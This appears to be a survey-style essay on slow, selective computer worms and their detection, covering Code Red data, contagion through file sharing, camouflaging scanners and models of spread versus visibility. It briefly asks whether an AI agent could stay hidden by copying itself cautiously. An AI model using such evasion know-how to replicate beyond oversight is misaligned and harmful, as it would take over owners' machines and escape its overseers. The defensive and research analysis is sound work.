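# Worms built to spread slowly and selectively, and how long they stayed unnoticed

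## Why fast worms are noticed and what restraint changes

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another. Some worms need a person to do something, such as open an attached file, while others spread without help by breaking into a running service through a flaw in its software. A host is any machine that a worm has infected or could infect. The payload is the part of the worm that does what its author intended beyond copying, such as stealing files or flooding a website with traffic. *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) describes worms with no working payload as by far the most common. Placing the first copies of a worm, which somebody has to do by hand, is called seeding.

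Worms began as tools. John Shoch and Jon Hupp of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center wrote five of them in 1982 for chores such as posting announcements, according to *Code-Red*, a case study by Moore, Shannon and Brown. The first worm to cause widespread havoc was Robert T. Morris's, released at 18:00 on 2 November 1988. At 00:34 that night, Andy Sudduth of Harvard was already warning that a virus might be loose on the internet. Later worms spread much faster. In January 2003, Slammer doubled in size every 8.5 seconds and infected more than 90 percent of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes, according to measurements in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003).

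A few worms spread slowly and selectively. The best known is Stuxnet, which sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. Such worms stayed hidden for months or years. How much of that time was due to their restraint, and could an AI agent gain as much by copying itself cautiously? Any answer requires a comparison with a fast, conspicuous worm, and Code Red is the best measured of these.

### Code Red, July 2001

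Code Red infected web servers that ran Microsoft's IIS software. The security firm eEye published the flaw on 18 June 2001 and Microsoft released a patch eight days later, but the owners of the servers infected in July had not installed it. Each copy of the worm ran a hundred threads (strands of a program that work in parallel). Most of them only generated random internet addresses and tried the same break-in on any machine that answered.

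The first version, which appeared on 12 July, had a bug. Its random number generator started from the same fixed values on every machine, so all copies worked through the same lists of addresses and the infection grew linearly. A version without the bug began to spread at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July. Moore and his co-authors counted more than 359,000 infected addresses in under 14 hours, with a peak of 2,000 new ones a minute.

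Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, found that a very old equation describes that day fairly well. Let N be the number of vulnerable machines and a the share of them already infected. Each of the N·a infected machines finds and infects K others per hour at the start, when every vulnerable machine is still free. Later it manages only K(1 − a), because a share a of its hits land on machines that already carry the worm. In a short time dt the new infections are therefore

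N da = (N a) K (1 − a) dt

N cancels, which leaves the logistic equation:

da/dt = K a (1 − a)

t is time in hours, and da/dt is how fast the infected share a grows. Growth is exponential while a is tiny, and the curve flattens as a approaches 1. This assumes that nobody patches or reboots machines and that every infected machine works at the same rate, which are acceptable assumptions for a single day.

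Staniford and his co-authors fitted K at about 1.8 per hour, using probe counts from one site, the Chemical Abstracts Service. Moore's group got 1.6 from its own monitor. At 1.8, the number of infected machines doubles every 23 minutes, and a worm starting from a single copy takes roughly seven hours to infect half of 360,000 servers.

Spreading like this is easy to notice because most guesses miss. Of the 4.3 billion possible addresses, about 360,000 led to a vulnerable server, so a random guess missed some 12,000 times for each hit. Moore's group detected infected machines from these misses by watching a block of addresses that made up one 256th of the internet and contained no machine the worm could infect. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to contact a machine that does not exist, so the group counted a host as infected once it had sent two connection requests to such addresses. Detectors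 for ordinary networks use the same sign. *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections* (Jung, Schechter and Berger, 2004) describes one that tracks whether a machine's first contacts with new addresses succeed or fail. *On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms* (Jung, Milito and Paxson, 2008) describes a later design that measures how quickly a machine starts connections to new destinations.

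People noticed the traffic even without a detector. By 16:30 UTC on 19 July, staff had put a filter on a campus router because of the congestion, which cut off part of the measurement group's data. On a mailing list for network operators, one participant reported that processor use on his core routers had jumped by 150 to 200 percent. In a reply, Abrahamsson (2001) described a customer whose line had filled with several megabits per second of scanning aimed at unused addresses.

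The worm also caused crashes. CERT/CC (2001), the emergency response centre at Carnegie Mellon, warned that unpatched routers in one Cisco home series would stop forwarding traffic when they received the worm's request, although the worm could not infect them. Cisco (2001) listed several of its own products that ran the vulnerable software, including telephone and voicemail servers. Printers and switches also crashed or rebooted. Some infected servers ran out of resources because the worm's limit on its own threads did not always work, and infected English-language servers showed visitors a page reading "Hacked By Chinese!". Owners could notice some of these effects even if they did not know their computers were running a web server.

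The first version of Code Red spread slowly but was still noticed quickly. Two network administrators sent eEye their packet logs on 13 July, one day after the first probes, and the firm published its findings four days later in *Initial analysis of the .ida "Code Red" Worm* (Maiffret, 2001). By then, administrators had seen attacks from more than 5,000 sources in three days. The bug that slowed the worm also made every copy attack the same addresses first, so those addresses were hit repeatedly. The longer *Full analysis of the .ida "Code Red" worm* (Maiffret, 2001) gives a second reason: intrusion detection systems already had a signature for the flaw, while the attacked servers kept no trace of the attack in their own logs. eEye had a stake in this argument, because it had published the flaw and was defending its practice of doing so. The argument still seems right, since a worm that uses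 a known flaw can set off an alarm with its first packet, however slowly it spreads.

### Four ways of holding back

Restraint means a smaller K in the equation. If each infected host finds 1.8 others per month instead of per hour, the curve keeps its shape and the seven hours become seven months. Each machine then sends very little on any given day. But a worm that guesses addresses at random still misses 12,000 times per victim, and seven months gives owners time to patch and replace machines, which the equation leaves out. Whoever writes a quiet worm therefore has reason to change more than its speed. *A Survey of Stealth Malware Attacks* (Rudd, Rozsa and colleagues, 2016) classes managing spread as a separate stealth technique, alongside hiding files and disguising code, because fewer infections lower the risk of discovery and limit collateral damage, which helps the malware survive longer.

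A spread limit is a rule in the code that caps how many copies the worm makes, how often, or by which routes. A worm might copy itself to three other machines, then stop. The limit reduces the worm's reach, and if so many copies fail that each infected host infects fewer than one other on average, the outbreak dies out before it gets anywhere useful. The rule also has to be coded correctly. Rhodes (2001), chief technologist of Congress's audit office, testified in *Information Security* that Morris meant his worm to infect each computer only once, but a bug let it copy itself hundreds of times, and about a tenth of the American computers on the internet effectively stopped.

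A worm can also show restraint by waiting before it spreads. Code Red II, an unrelated worm that used the same flaw in August 2001, lay dormant for a day on each new host before it began to probe others. An administrator who checked the logs from the hour when the trouble started would find nothing odd. The delay added a day to each generation, but Moore's group stresses that the worm could still reach a great many machines.

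A worm with a target check tests a machine before it installs, spreads or delivers its payload. For example, it might install only where it finds one particular bank's payment software. The author must know beforehand what the target's machines look like, and a mistake in the test means missing the target altogether. The test also stays in the code, where anyone who takes the program apart can see whom it was meant for. Code Red had small checks of this kind, but they did little to contain it. It went dormant where it found a certain file on the disk, and it defaced only English-language servers.

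A kill date is a date in the code after which the worm stops spreading or running. Code Red II's was 1 October 2001. On that date the author loses every host, whether or not the work is finished, and has to release the worm again to regain access. Kill dates also depend on infected computers having correct clocks. The original Code Red followed a monthly schedule, spreading until the 19th, then attacking the White House website, then going dormant. Staniford and his co-authors explain that machines with wrong clocks kept it active through the dormant period. On 1 August it began spreading widely again and reached about 275,000 addresses in a day.

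In the last form, the worm travels inside normal traffic. An infected web server might pass it to visiting browsers, and an infected browser might pass it to the next vulnerable server its user opens. Staniford's group proposed this method and called it contagion. The worm never searches for victims, so it avoids the 12,000 misses, but the web version needs two flaws, one in the server and one in the browser, and its speed depends on users' browsing habits. Weaver and colleagues add that hiding the copy inside ordinary messages helps little if choosing the recipients exposes the worm.

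### Four dates that are easy to confuse

People usually state how long a worm stayed hidden as a single number of years, but they can measure those years between several different points. First use is the day the program first ran on a machine its author was not authorized to use. The first captured sample is the first copy to enter a defender's collection, whether or not anyone looked at it. Public recognition comes when someone openly identifies the program as malicious. Activity ends when the last copy stops running.

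Lantern is an invented worm. Its author seeds it in 2004. In 2006 an antivirus company's automatic system stores a copy, which nobody opens. The last running copy shuts itself down in 2009. In 2014 a researcher comes across the stored file and publishes an analysis. No victim has Lantern on its network for longer than eight months.

The headline claim that Lantern went "undetected for ten years" is true only if it means that ten years passed between first use and public recognition. Lantern operated for just the first five of those years, a defender had a copy after two, and the longest it went unnoticed in any one organisation was eight months. Nothing was running in the last five years that could have revealed Lantern, so those years are no evidence that its restraint worked.

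Time to recognition is the time from a worm's first use to its public recognition, and dwell time is the time from an intrusion into one organisation to its detection there. Lantern's time to recognition was ten years, while its dwell time was at most eight months. When the date of first use is unknown, analysts use the build date recorded in the program instead. A program is built before it is used, so counting from the build date overstates the time to recognition. An author can also forge the build date.

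Code Red went unrecognized for five days, from 12 to 17 July. Its activity had no clear end date, since the worm was still returning every month when Staniford and his co-authors wrote about it in 2002. Dates can be inconsistent even for an outbreak that so many people watched. *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* (Moore and Shannon, 2001) gives the start of the virulent version as 19 July near the top of the page and 17 July near the bottom.

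### Why the kind of evidence matters

Two sound methods gave different estimates of how many vulnerable machines were patched between Code Red's two outbreaks. When the worm resumed spreading on 1 August, its K had fallen to about 0.7, from which Staniford's group inferred that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the machines. Moore's group probed ten thousand of the originally infected addresses every day and found that only about a third had been patched before the second outbreak began. Filtered or disconnected machines may account for part of the gap, but someone who had only the curve would still have overestimated how much patching administrators had done.

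Monitoring can miss a worm's arrival or overstate its spread. Code Red II sent seven of every eight probes to addresses near its host, so its arrival was indistinguishable from existing traffic at the San Diego monitor. Counting addresses overstated how many computers the original Code Red had infected. Two million addresses sent out that worm in the first half of August, but no more than about 143,000 were active in any ten minutes, largely because internet providers keep assigning new addresses to the same computer.

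A quiet worm makes all of this harder, and it helps to distinguish the kinds of evidence. Proposals and simulations show what could work against defenders who do not react. Models show how an outcome depends on quantities such as K, if their assumptions hold. Dissected code is the firmest evidence of what a program would do on a given machine, but it cannot show where the program went. That requires outbreak records, which have the gaps just described. A case series compares several worms, but includes only those that somebody eventually found. The only evidence of a worm that nobody studied is often hearsay, such as the report Maiffret passed on from "friends" of an earlier, smaller relative of Code Red that had apparently gone unnoticed. Detection statistics cover far more intrusions, but most are by human attackers rather than worms, and the statistics measure dwell time in single organisations.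 Tests of AI systems, and incidents involving them, help show whether an agent could carry out the steps at all, but not how long it would then stay hidden.

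## Early research on worms that hide in normal traffic

Staniford and colleagues proposed contagion in 2002 as a warning. They thought automatic defences against fast worms might become possible, and that these would react to machines that suddenly contacted many more addresses than usual. A patient attacker could evade such defences by making no unusual contacts.

### Infection by ordinary visits

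In their basic example, the attacker infects one web server and waits. The server sends a copy of the worm along with the page to each vulnerable browser that visits, and the browser later adds a copy to its requests to other vulnerable servers. The worm spreads through people's normal browsing, much as a contagious disease spreads through normal contact.

Users had a reason to open every connection in this scheme, and each one reaches a machine that exists and answers. A monitor could detect only that the transfer is slightly larger than it should be, and for a music file the difference is negligible. It might still catch the copy if it could interpret the protocol (the rules by which two programs exchange messages) well enough to recognise an abnormal request. In 2002 the authors knew of no intrusion detection system with such a module for KaZaA, the file-sharing program that became their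 main example.

The attacker could also send commands and retrieve stolen data along these paths, as long as the hosts' own traffic was frequent and heavy enough. Or the attacker could stop hiding at a chosen moment and use all the hosts at once.

The authors conceded that a reader might find the web version a clear threat in theory but a less serious one in practice. The worm can reach only machines that have one of the two flaws it needs, and only along the routes that their users browse. Its spread depends on which sites people actually visit, even if the web is, as some researchers had argued, a "small world" in which a few links connect any page to any other. Someone who reads the same four websites every day can infect at most four servers.

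File-sharing networks removed most of these obstacles. KaZaA users downloaded music and other files from each other's computers, so every copy of the program was both a client and a server, and a worm might need only one flaw instead of two. Each computer connected to many others and often exchanged large files. Security staff gave these programs little attention. The programs also ran on people's own desktops, where an attacker could expect to find passwords and credit card numbers. Much of the traffic was pirated music or pornography, so the authors suspected that users would be reluctant to draw attention to anything odd.

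Contagion worms can also exploit flaws that let a machine infect only those that connect to it first, because these worms can wait for a connection. Such flaws are useless to a fast scanning worm, which has to make the first contact itself.

### From nine million addresses to ten million hosts

To estimate how far a contagion worm might spread, the authors used a record of KaZaA traffic at the border of a large university in November 2001. The record also included traffic from Morpheus, a related program that used the same port and, at the time, the same network. They kept only connections that both sides had properly opened and closed, which removed scans and other failed attempts and left 5 to 10 million connections a day.

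Over the month, 5,800 campus machines connected with about 9 million distinct remote addresses. *How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002), a set of slides from April 2002, gives the exact count as 9,127,468. On average, each campus machine dealt with at least 1,570 remote addresses, or more than fifty a day. A detector that counts new contacts would have had to accept that rate as normal for these machines, and a contagion worm would not have added to it.

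The estimate follows from the count if the worm controls all 5,800 campus machines on the first day and one flaw works against every client. Each remote machine that completes a connection with the campus is then infected, and after a month the attacker has about 9 million hosts. This leaves out infections between remote machines, which would speed up the spread and carry the worm to people who never exchange files with the university. The paper's abstract gives the total as "upwards of 10,000,000" hosts, but the paper includes no calculation for the last million, which presumably represents these further infections.

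The assumption of a single shared flaw has some support. KaZaA's messages had variable-length headers, a common place for programming errors, and the authors would not have been surprised to find a usable flaw. They also thought that one program would usually dominate a file-sharing network. But they could not easily separate KaZaA from Morpheus in their data, and Morpheus moved to a different network in early 2002, months after the recording. If only half of the clients had the flaw, the 9 million would shrink to about 4.5 million. The flaw would also have to work whichever side opened the connection, because the count includes both cases. A footnote adds that KaZaA already came with a remote access backdoor, which the authors set aside for the sake of argument, though anyone who controlled it might not have needed a flaw.

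Counting each address as one computer is riskier. Several computers can share one address, which makes the count too low, and one computer can use many addresses in a month, which makes it too high. The authors admitted that they did not know the precise number of computers but still considered 9 million a reasonable estimate. That estimate is open to doubt because a two-week count of Code Red addresses far exceeded the number of infected machines.

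The third assumption, a fully infected campus, requires the attacker to give up stealth at the start. The authors suggest choosing a university with careless security, breaking into one machine there, and finding the rest by "noisy" scanning inside the campus network, after which the worm would turn quiet. Such a university probably existed, but the scanning leaves traces that somebody may find later. The estimate also depends heavily on the scanning's success, because most of the remote machines connected with only one or two campus machines during the month. If the worm infected only a tenth of the campus machines, a remote machine that connected with one of them would have a one in ten chance of connecting with an infected one.

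The number of KaZaA users was also unknown. The program's distributors claimed more than 30 million downloads, but some people had downloaded it repeatedly, some had stopped using it, and some had got it elsewhere. The authors did not know whether this university was typical or how much its machines exchanged files among themselves. They expected the actual spread to take much less than a month but gave no figure, and said they were building a simulator to find out.

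One pattern in the data suggested that the worm might spread easily. Among remote machines with three or more campus contacts, the number of machines fell by a factor of a little over four each time the number of contacts doubled. Networks with a few very well-connected members often have this pattern, and an infection that reaches those members early can spread to many others. However, the campus machines did not follow the pattern, and the authors warned that the theory might not apply.

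The recording shows that ordinary file-sharing at one university reached millions of addresses in a month, and real traffic is a better basis than invented traffic. It doesn't show that a worm would have survived spreading this way, because nobody built one. The nearest real case is Stuxnet 0.5, an early version of Stuxnet that spread through files engineers exchanged in their normal work.

### Worms that search but disguise it

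Other researchers kept the random search for victims and looked for ways to make it less visible. One sign of a scanning worm is that it keeps searching after it has infected nearly every machine it can. Staniford and colleagues had simulated a worm that avoids this, although they were mainly interested in speed. Its copies all work through the same shuffled list of addresses, each from a different starting point. When a copy reaches a machine that is already infected, it moves to another place in the list. Once the simulated infection had passed the halfway point, some copies detected that few victims were left and stopped. By the time the worm had infected 99.99 percent of the population, most copies had stopped scanning.

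Ma, Voelker and Savage studied how worms could stop spreading as a separate problem in *Self-Stopping Worms* (2005). Each copy uses its own hits to estimate how far the infection has spread. The more often it finds machines that are already infected, the fewer victims are likely to remain. The copies don't need to exchange messages to do this. Such a worm leaves fewer traces after the outbreak, but it is as noticeable as any other while it is growing, which is when people noticed Code Red.

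*On Detecting Camouflaging Worm* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2006) describes a worm designed to hide its growth. Detectors at the time collected scans from sensors across the internet and looked for a high total, a large variance or an exponential rise. Only some copies of this worm scan at any moment, and each copy becomes less likely to scan as more machines are infected. The number of active copies therefore stays near a level that changes at random.

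The effect is easy to see in the logistic equation, da/dt = K a (1 − a), where a is the infected share of the vulnerable machines. The first a stands for the machines that are out looking for victims. If the worm holds their share at a roughly constant level c, the equation becomes

da/dt = K c (1 − a)

Instead of rising exponentially, the infection grows at an almost steady rate, as the first version of Code Red did because of its bug, and slows when few uninfected targets remain. With Code Red's K of 1.8 per hour and only 3,600 infected servers active at once, the worm would have needed a little under two days to infect half of Code Red's 360,000 servers, instead of seven hours.

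The authors simulated many such worms against a background of real scanning traffic, with as many vulnerable machines as Code Red had infected. They set all the detectors to a similarly low rate of false alarms. The last two columns below include only the worms that each detector caught, except in the first row, where the detector missed all of them.

| What the detector looks for | Worms detected | Vulnerable machines infected by then | Time to detection |
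|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth | 0% | 100% | never |
| High average volume | 14% | 7.5% | 31 hours |
| Large variance | 48% | 14.4% | 39 hours |
| Rhythm, without training on the worm | 96.4% | 4.4% | 28 hours |
| Rhythm, after training on the worm | 99.3% | 2.8% | 24 hours |

The last two rows show the authors' own detector. A worm that keeps correcting its volume makes the traffic rise and fall in a regular rhythm, which stands out when the traffic is broken down into frequencies. Normal scanning has no such rhythm. The authors measured the difference by dividing the geometric mean of the powers at all frequencies by their arithmetic mean. Four frequencies with equal power give a result of 1, while powers of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give about 0.13. Real background traffic averaged between 0.45 and 0.95 on the twelve ports they list, and the camouflaging worms scored much lower.

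The disguise worked against the detectors it was designed for, but it created a new pattern that made the worm detectable. It is unclear how far this holds beyond the simulation, because the same people designed both the worm and the detector that beat it. Another worm might have a different rhythm or none. The comparison also favours the worm because Yu and colleagues mention, but did not test, detectors that watch a single machine for failed first contacts, like those described in connection with Code Red. Such detectors do not need the total, and an active copy of the worm still guesses addresses at random and misses nearly every time.

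*Characterizing Internet Worm Infection Structure* (Wang, Chen and Chen, 2010) models an outbreak as a family tree in which each new victim is equally likely to have caught the worm from any machine that already had it. On average, half of the machines in such a tree never infect another. Each new victim starts out having infected no one, and if half of the existing machines are also in this group, every second infection on average comes from one of them. Two infections therefore add two machines to the group and remove one, which keeps its share at half. A quarter of the machines infect one other, an eighth infect two, and more than 98 percent infect no more than five.

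Defenders can exploit the few machines with many children. The authors had in mind Conficker C, a worm whose copies found each other by scanning and formed a network, so one copy could lead an investigator to others. In their simulation, examining the 3.125 percent of machines with the most children exposed 22.36 percent of the network, compared with 9.10 percent for the same number of machines picked at random.

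A worm's author could undermine this method by capping how many others each infected machine can infect, and Wang and colleagues conclude that a cap would not greatly slow the worm. Their infection tree makes this plausible, because three quarters of the infections in it are the first or second caused by a given machine. Even a cap of two would directly block only the remaining quarter, and other machines could still find those victims. But the model assumes that nobody cleans or patches a machine, which Wang and colleagues call the worst case. The cap would also do little to reduce scanning, because a machine would scan less only if it stopped searching after reaching the cap, and many machines would never reach it.

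### A slowed worm against a trained detector

*PORTFILER* (Ongun, Spohngellert and colleagues, 2021) tested whether slowing down helps a scanning worm avoid detection. The researchers released WannaCry, a ransomware worm that had infected more than 300,000 machines in 2017, in an isolated network of 50 virtual machines, where it infected 48. They then made versions that probed 2 to 128 times more slowly and mixed them into a day of real university traffic from September 2019. They scored detectors on a combination of the share of attack minutes flagged and the share of alarms that were correct, with 1 being a perfect score. A standard detector scored above 0.99 on the original worm. When the worm was slowed 64 times, one passage in the paper puts that detector's score at around 0.2 on the busiest ports, but a later comparison gives 0.62 for one of those ports. The researchers' best detector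 still scored 0.93 on that port, and above 0.8 on both web ports when the worm was slowed 128 times. However, they had tuned it on other slowed versions of WannaCry. A version without this advantage was less resistant to slowing, but still generally did better than the standard detector on the web ports. These results come from a 2017 worm in 2019 traffic and should not be taken as a measure of present detectors.

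The slowest version was still quite fast. The original contacted about 14,000 outside addresses a minute from its 48 machines. The slowest version ran at 1/128 of that rate, which is about 110 addresses a minute, or more than 150,000 a day. A worm whose author was willing to wait months could use a far lower rate.

In a second test, the researchers replaced most of the worm's new addresses with ones that campus machines had contacted before. This comes closer to hiding in normal traffic, and the standard detector scored only 0.27, against 0.86 for the tuned one. But the worm still opened its own connections, which a detector could count, whereas a contagion worm opens none. The PORTFILER results therefore weaken the case for slow scanning but do little to weaken the 2002 proposal.

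### What the simulations leave out

The camouflage model treats each machine as immune, vulnerable or infected. It leaves out crashes and owners who notice that their computer has become slow. Code Red II, a real worm, worked properly only on Windows 2000 servers and crashed Windows NT servers instead of infecting them. A contagion worm with a similar fault would crash machines that its hosts normally contact. If it had 9 million hosts and one in 10,000 crashed on a given day, 900 owners would have some reason to investigate. Most would just restart the computer, but a single owner who sent the file to an antivirus company could expose the whole infection.

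The worm also has to exist somewhere on the machine. Staniford and colleagues point out that a file-integrity checker such as Tripwire might find a contagion worm that network monitors had missed. These programs record the state of a computer's important files and report any change, regardless of how rarely the worm copies itself or whose connections it uses.

Human attention is hard to simulate because it depends so much on circumstances. According to the same authors, as of 2002 people had identified large worms mainly through informal discussion on a few mailing lists. This took hours at least, and it worked because many administrators saw the same strange traffic on the same day. The victims of a contagion worm would have less to compare. One might notice a changed file and another a crash a month later, and a KaZaA user might prefer not to report anything.

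Conspicuous traffic may not get prompt attention either. When Ongun and colleagues ran PORTFILER on unaltered traffic from two universities, they found a machine that had tried to reach more than 15,000 outside addresses in under 90 minutes. At least 14,000 of the attempts had failed. The university's security staff confirmed the activity was malicious. The researchers suspected WannaCry, more than two years after its outbreak.

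Early discovery would hinder a slow worm more than a fast one. Code Red had reached most of its victims before anyone could organise a response. Staniford and colleagues note that defenders who find a contagion worm early enough may have much more time to analyse it while most of its potential victims are still uninfected.

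## Models of the trade-off between spread and detection

How soon defenders find a slow worm depends on how many hosts it has infected and for how long, because the owner of each infected host has another chance every day to notice something wrong. Exposure combines these two factors by adding up the number of days each host has been infected, and is measured in host-days. Ten hosts infected for thirty days each add up to 300 host-days, as do 300 hosts infected for one day each.

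### An illustration with an assumed detection rate

Suppose that each infected host has the same small chance, h, of leading to public recognition of the worm on any given day. The worm gets through one host-day unnoticed with probability 1 − h, and through a longer exposure with that number multiplied by itself once per host-day. For small h the result is very nearly

chance of remaining unnoticed = exp(−h × exposure)

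The numbers below use an assumed value of h = 0.00001, not a measured one. At that rate, a single infected machine would take 100,000 days on average, or about 274 years, to reveal the worm. The chance of remaining unnoticed falls to one half at an exposure of 0.693/h, or about 69,300 host-days.

A worm that stays on fifty hosts reaches that exposure after about 3.8 years. A worm that starts on ten hosts and doubles every 30 days reaches it in about 220 days, when it has about 1,600 hosts. Half of the growing worm's exposure comes from the last 30 days.

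If the same worm doubles every 60 days instead of every 30, it lasts about 380 days instead of 220 and reaches about 810 hosts. Halving the growth rate therefore makes it last 73 percent longer. It doesn't last twice as long, or 440 days, because it spends twice as long at each size and so reaches the same total exposure at half the size, one 60-day doubling earlier.

Since h is a guess, the table shows, for several values of h, when the worm has an even chance of having been recognised.

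| Assumed h per host per day | 50 hosts, no growth | 10 hosts, doubling every 30 days | 10 hosts, doubling every 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 139 days | 123 days | 190 days |
| 0.00001 | 3.8 years | 220 days | 380 days |
| 0.000001 | 38 years | 319 days | 579 days |

If each host is ten times less conspicuous, the worm of constant size stays unnoticed ten times as long. The worm that doubles every 30 days gains only about 100 days, because in that time it grows to ten times as many hosts. Chance also affects the time to detection much more for the worm that doesn't grow. At the middle value of h, that worm has a one in ten chance of being recognised within 211 days and a one in ten chance of lasting more than 12.6 years. For the worm that doubles every 30 days, the corresponding times are 140 and 272 days.

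With a constant h, the average exposure at recognition is 1/h, or 100,000 host-days, however the worm grows. An attacker who only wants machine time, for example to send spam, therefore gets the same total on average from a slow worm as from a fast one, but gets it later. If the attacker wants a certain number of hosts, a slower worm is less likely to reach that number unnoticed. The worm that doubles every 30 days has roughly a 50 percent chance of reaching 1,600 hosts unnoticed, while the one that doubles every 60 days has a 25 percent chance, unless its slowness also halves h.

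Spreading slowly can still help the attacker in two situations. The attacker may need the worm to go undetected for a long time, perhaps to wait for a document that nobody has written yet. Or slower spreading may make each infected host much less conspicuous, as it would for a worm that people notice mainly by its scanning.

### Why a cap per host does not cap the outbreak

An outbreak can grow large even when each host may infect only a few machines. With a cap of three, like Stuxnet's, one host can infect three others, those three can infect nine, and the tenth generation alone can contain 59,049 machines. Even with a cap of two, a worm that Wang and colleagues simulated infected most vulnerable machines within 17 hours.

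What matters is the reproduction number, R, the average number of further hosts that one infected host actually infects. If every copy makes three attempts and each succeeds with probability q, then R is 3q. One seed infects R hosts on average, those infect R² more, and so on. When R is below 1, the total has a finite average:

1 + R + R² + R³ + ... = 1/(1 − R)

*Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* (Arinaminpathy and McLean, 2009) uses this formula for animal diseases that occasionally infect people. The average outbreak has two cases per seed at R = 0.5, ten at R = 0.9 and a hundred at R = 0.99. A worm's author who wants a contained outbreak therefore has to estimate how often copies will succeed on networks the author has probably never seen. With a cap of three attempts per copy, a success rate of 30 percent gives an average of ten hosts per seed. At 35 percent, R is slightly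 greater than 1 and the formula no longer gives any limit.

An R above 1 makes lasting growth possible but not certain, since the first few copies may all fail by chance. In Arinaminpathy and McLean's model, an outbreak with n seeds dies out with probability 1/Rⁿ. When R is 1.1, this probability is 91 percent with one seed and 39 percent with ten. Some carriers in this model infect many others, while most infect nobody. If every copy instead makes exactly three attempts, the probability falls to about 74 percent with one seed and 5 percent with ten. A strict cap on attempts can therefore make a worm with a given R more likely to survive its first generations.

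Slowness alone doesn't stop an outbreak, because R, the average number of machines each infected host infects, depends on how many attempts the host makes in total, not on how quickly it makes them. *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, 2005) models worms that guess addresses at random, including stealthy ones that stop scanning from time to time. In this model, R is M × p, where M is the total number of attempts each host makes and p is the share of addresses that lead to a vulnerable machine. Code Red would have been certain to die out only if each host had made no more than 11,930 attempts.

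The three researchers based a defence on this. A network would limit how many different addresses each machine could contact over weeks or months, regardless of how fast it contacted them. They calculated that with a limit of 10,000, there was a 99 percent chance that Code Red would have infected fewer than 360 machines. Such a limit would catch slow scanning, which limits on the rate of new contacts miss, but it would do little against a contagion worm, which makes no contacts of its own.

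When owners clean or replace infected machines, a worm that spreads too slowly dies out. A host that infects k others per day and stays infected for L days infects k × L others in total, a number called R. For a worm to double every 60 days when nobody cleans anything, each host has to infect one other about every 87 days. If owners then clean or replace infected machines after less than 87 days on average, R falls below 1 and the worm cannot keep growing.

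### Spreading openly first and quietly later

The worms so far keep to one behaviour. Eshghi, Sarkar and Venkatesh (2015), in *Visibility-Aware Optimal Contagion of Malware Epidemics*, let the attacker switch between an aggressive and a quiet variant during the outbreak. Every machine in their model is in one of four states:

| State | Description | Visible to defenders | Spreads the malware |
|---|---|---|---|
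| Susceptible | Not infected | No | No |
| Germinator | One of a small, fixed group that the attacker controls directly | Yes | Yes, in either variant |
| Zombie | Carries the aggressive variant | Yes | Yes, to any susceptible machine it meets |
| Passive | Carries the quiet variant | No | No |

The attacker decides only what the germinators do when they meet a susceptible machine. They can turn it into a zombie, turn it into a passive or leave it alone. The zombies then make more zombies without further instructions. The attacker tries to maximise

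J = ∫ [f(Z + P) − g(Z)] dt, from time 0 to a fixed end time T

Z and P are the shares of machines that are zombies and passives. At each moment, f is the damage that infected machines do, counting both kinds equally, and g is the penalty for being visible, which depends only on the zombies. Under the model's assumptions, each additional infected machine adds no more damage than the one before, and each additional zombie adds at least as much to the penalty as the one before.

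They proved that the best plan has a single switching time, t*. Until then, the germinators turn every susceptible machine they meet into a zombie, and afterwards they create only passives. The attacker is free to mix the two, but a mixture is never better. An early zombie has a long time to infect others. One created near the end has little time but still adds to the worm's visibility, so the attacker does better with a passive.

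In the basic model, existing zombies keep infecting machines after the switch, until time T. In a second version, the germinators can also convert zombies into passives, and the best plan is to start doing so at the switch time t*. Because the attacker can convert zombies later, it pays to keep making them for longer than in the basic model. A single switch is still the best plan in a third version, where defenders restrict contact between machines as the number of zombies grows.

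The plan is easy to carry out because the attacker only has to program one switch time into a few machines. In simulations, the best fixed mixture of the two variants typically scored about 10 percent below the plan with a switch. Random errors of up to 30 percent of t* in the germinators' clocks lowered the attacker's score by only 10 to 15 percent.

This does not rule out being slow from the start, because the theorem allows t* to be zero. The proof implies that this happens whenever the first zombie adds at least as much visibility penalty as damage. That is impossible with the functions in the main simulations, where damage is the square root of the infected share and the visibility penalty is 0.7 times the share of zombies. When 1 percent of the machines are infected, a small increase in zombies adds about seven times as much damage as visibility penalty. The two become equal only when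 51 percent are infected. With a steeper visibility penalty, or damage that rises less sharply at first, silence from the first day could be optimal under the same theorem.

In the model's first two versions, visibility lowers the attacker's score but never ends the attack, and in the third it slows the spread without stopping it. In the exposure model, however, the attack ends the first time it is recognized, so the attacker has much more reason to avoid zombies early on.

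The fixed end time also favours infecting machines early, because a machine infected on the first day does damage for the whole period. Quiet spreading is at a further disadvantage because passives never infect other machines and only the small group of germinators can create them. The attacker cannot choose a variant that spreads by itself at a low rate. The paper mentions that the attacker could also be allowed to choose the zombies' rate of spread, but leaves this to future work. Its theorem therefore compares aggressive spreading with germinators placing copies that do not spread, and shows little about a worm that copies itself slowly.

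Stuxnet went in the opposite direction. Eshghi and colleagues note that its makers released a faster-spreading second version because they worried about the limited spread of the first. They also concede that a model with separate groups of machines would suit Stuxnet better, because its makers wanted to infect machines in one particular region while keeping visible infections to a minimum overall.

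### When to release it

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, consider an earlier decision. A government has a way into an adversary's computers and must decide whether to use it now or keep it for a more important occasion. They describe this resource with two probabilities:

- Stealth is the chance that the resource will still work in the next period, say a year later, if its owner uses it now.
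- Persistence is the chance that it will still work then if its owner does not use it now.

The owner knows what is at stake this year but only the odds for future years. The best policy is then a threshold: use the resource if the stakes are at least that high, and otherwise wait. Let q be the chance that a year's stakes reach the threshold, G the average gain when they do, and w a discount for having to wait a year. The value V of the resource is

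V = q (G + w × stealth × V) + (1 − q) × w × persistence × V

The first part covers the years in which the owner uses the resource and the second part the years in which the owner waits. Solving for V gives

V = q G / [1 − w × persistence + q w (persistence − stealth)]

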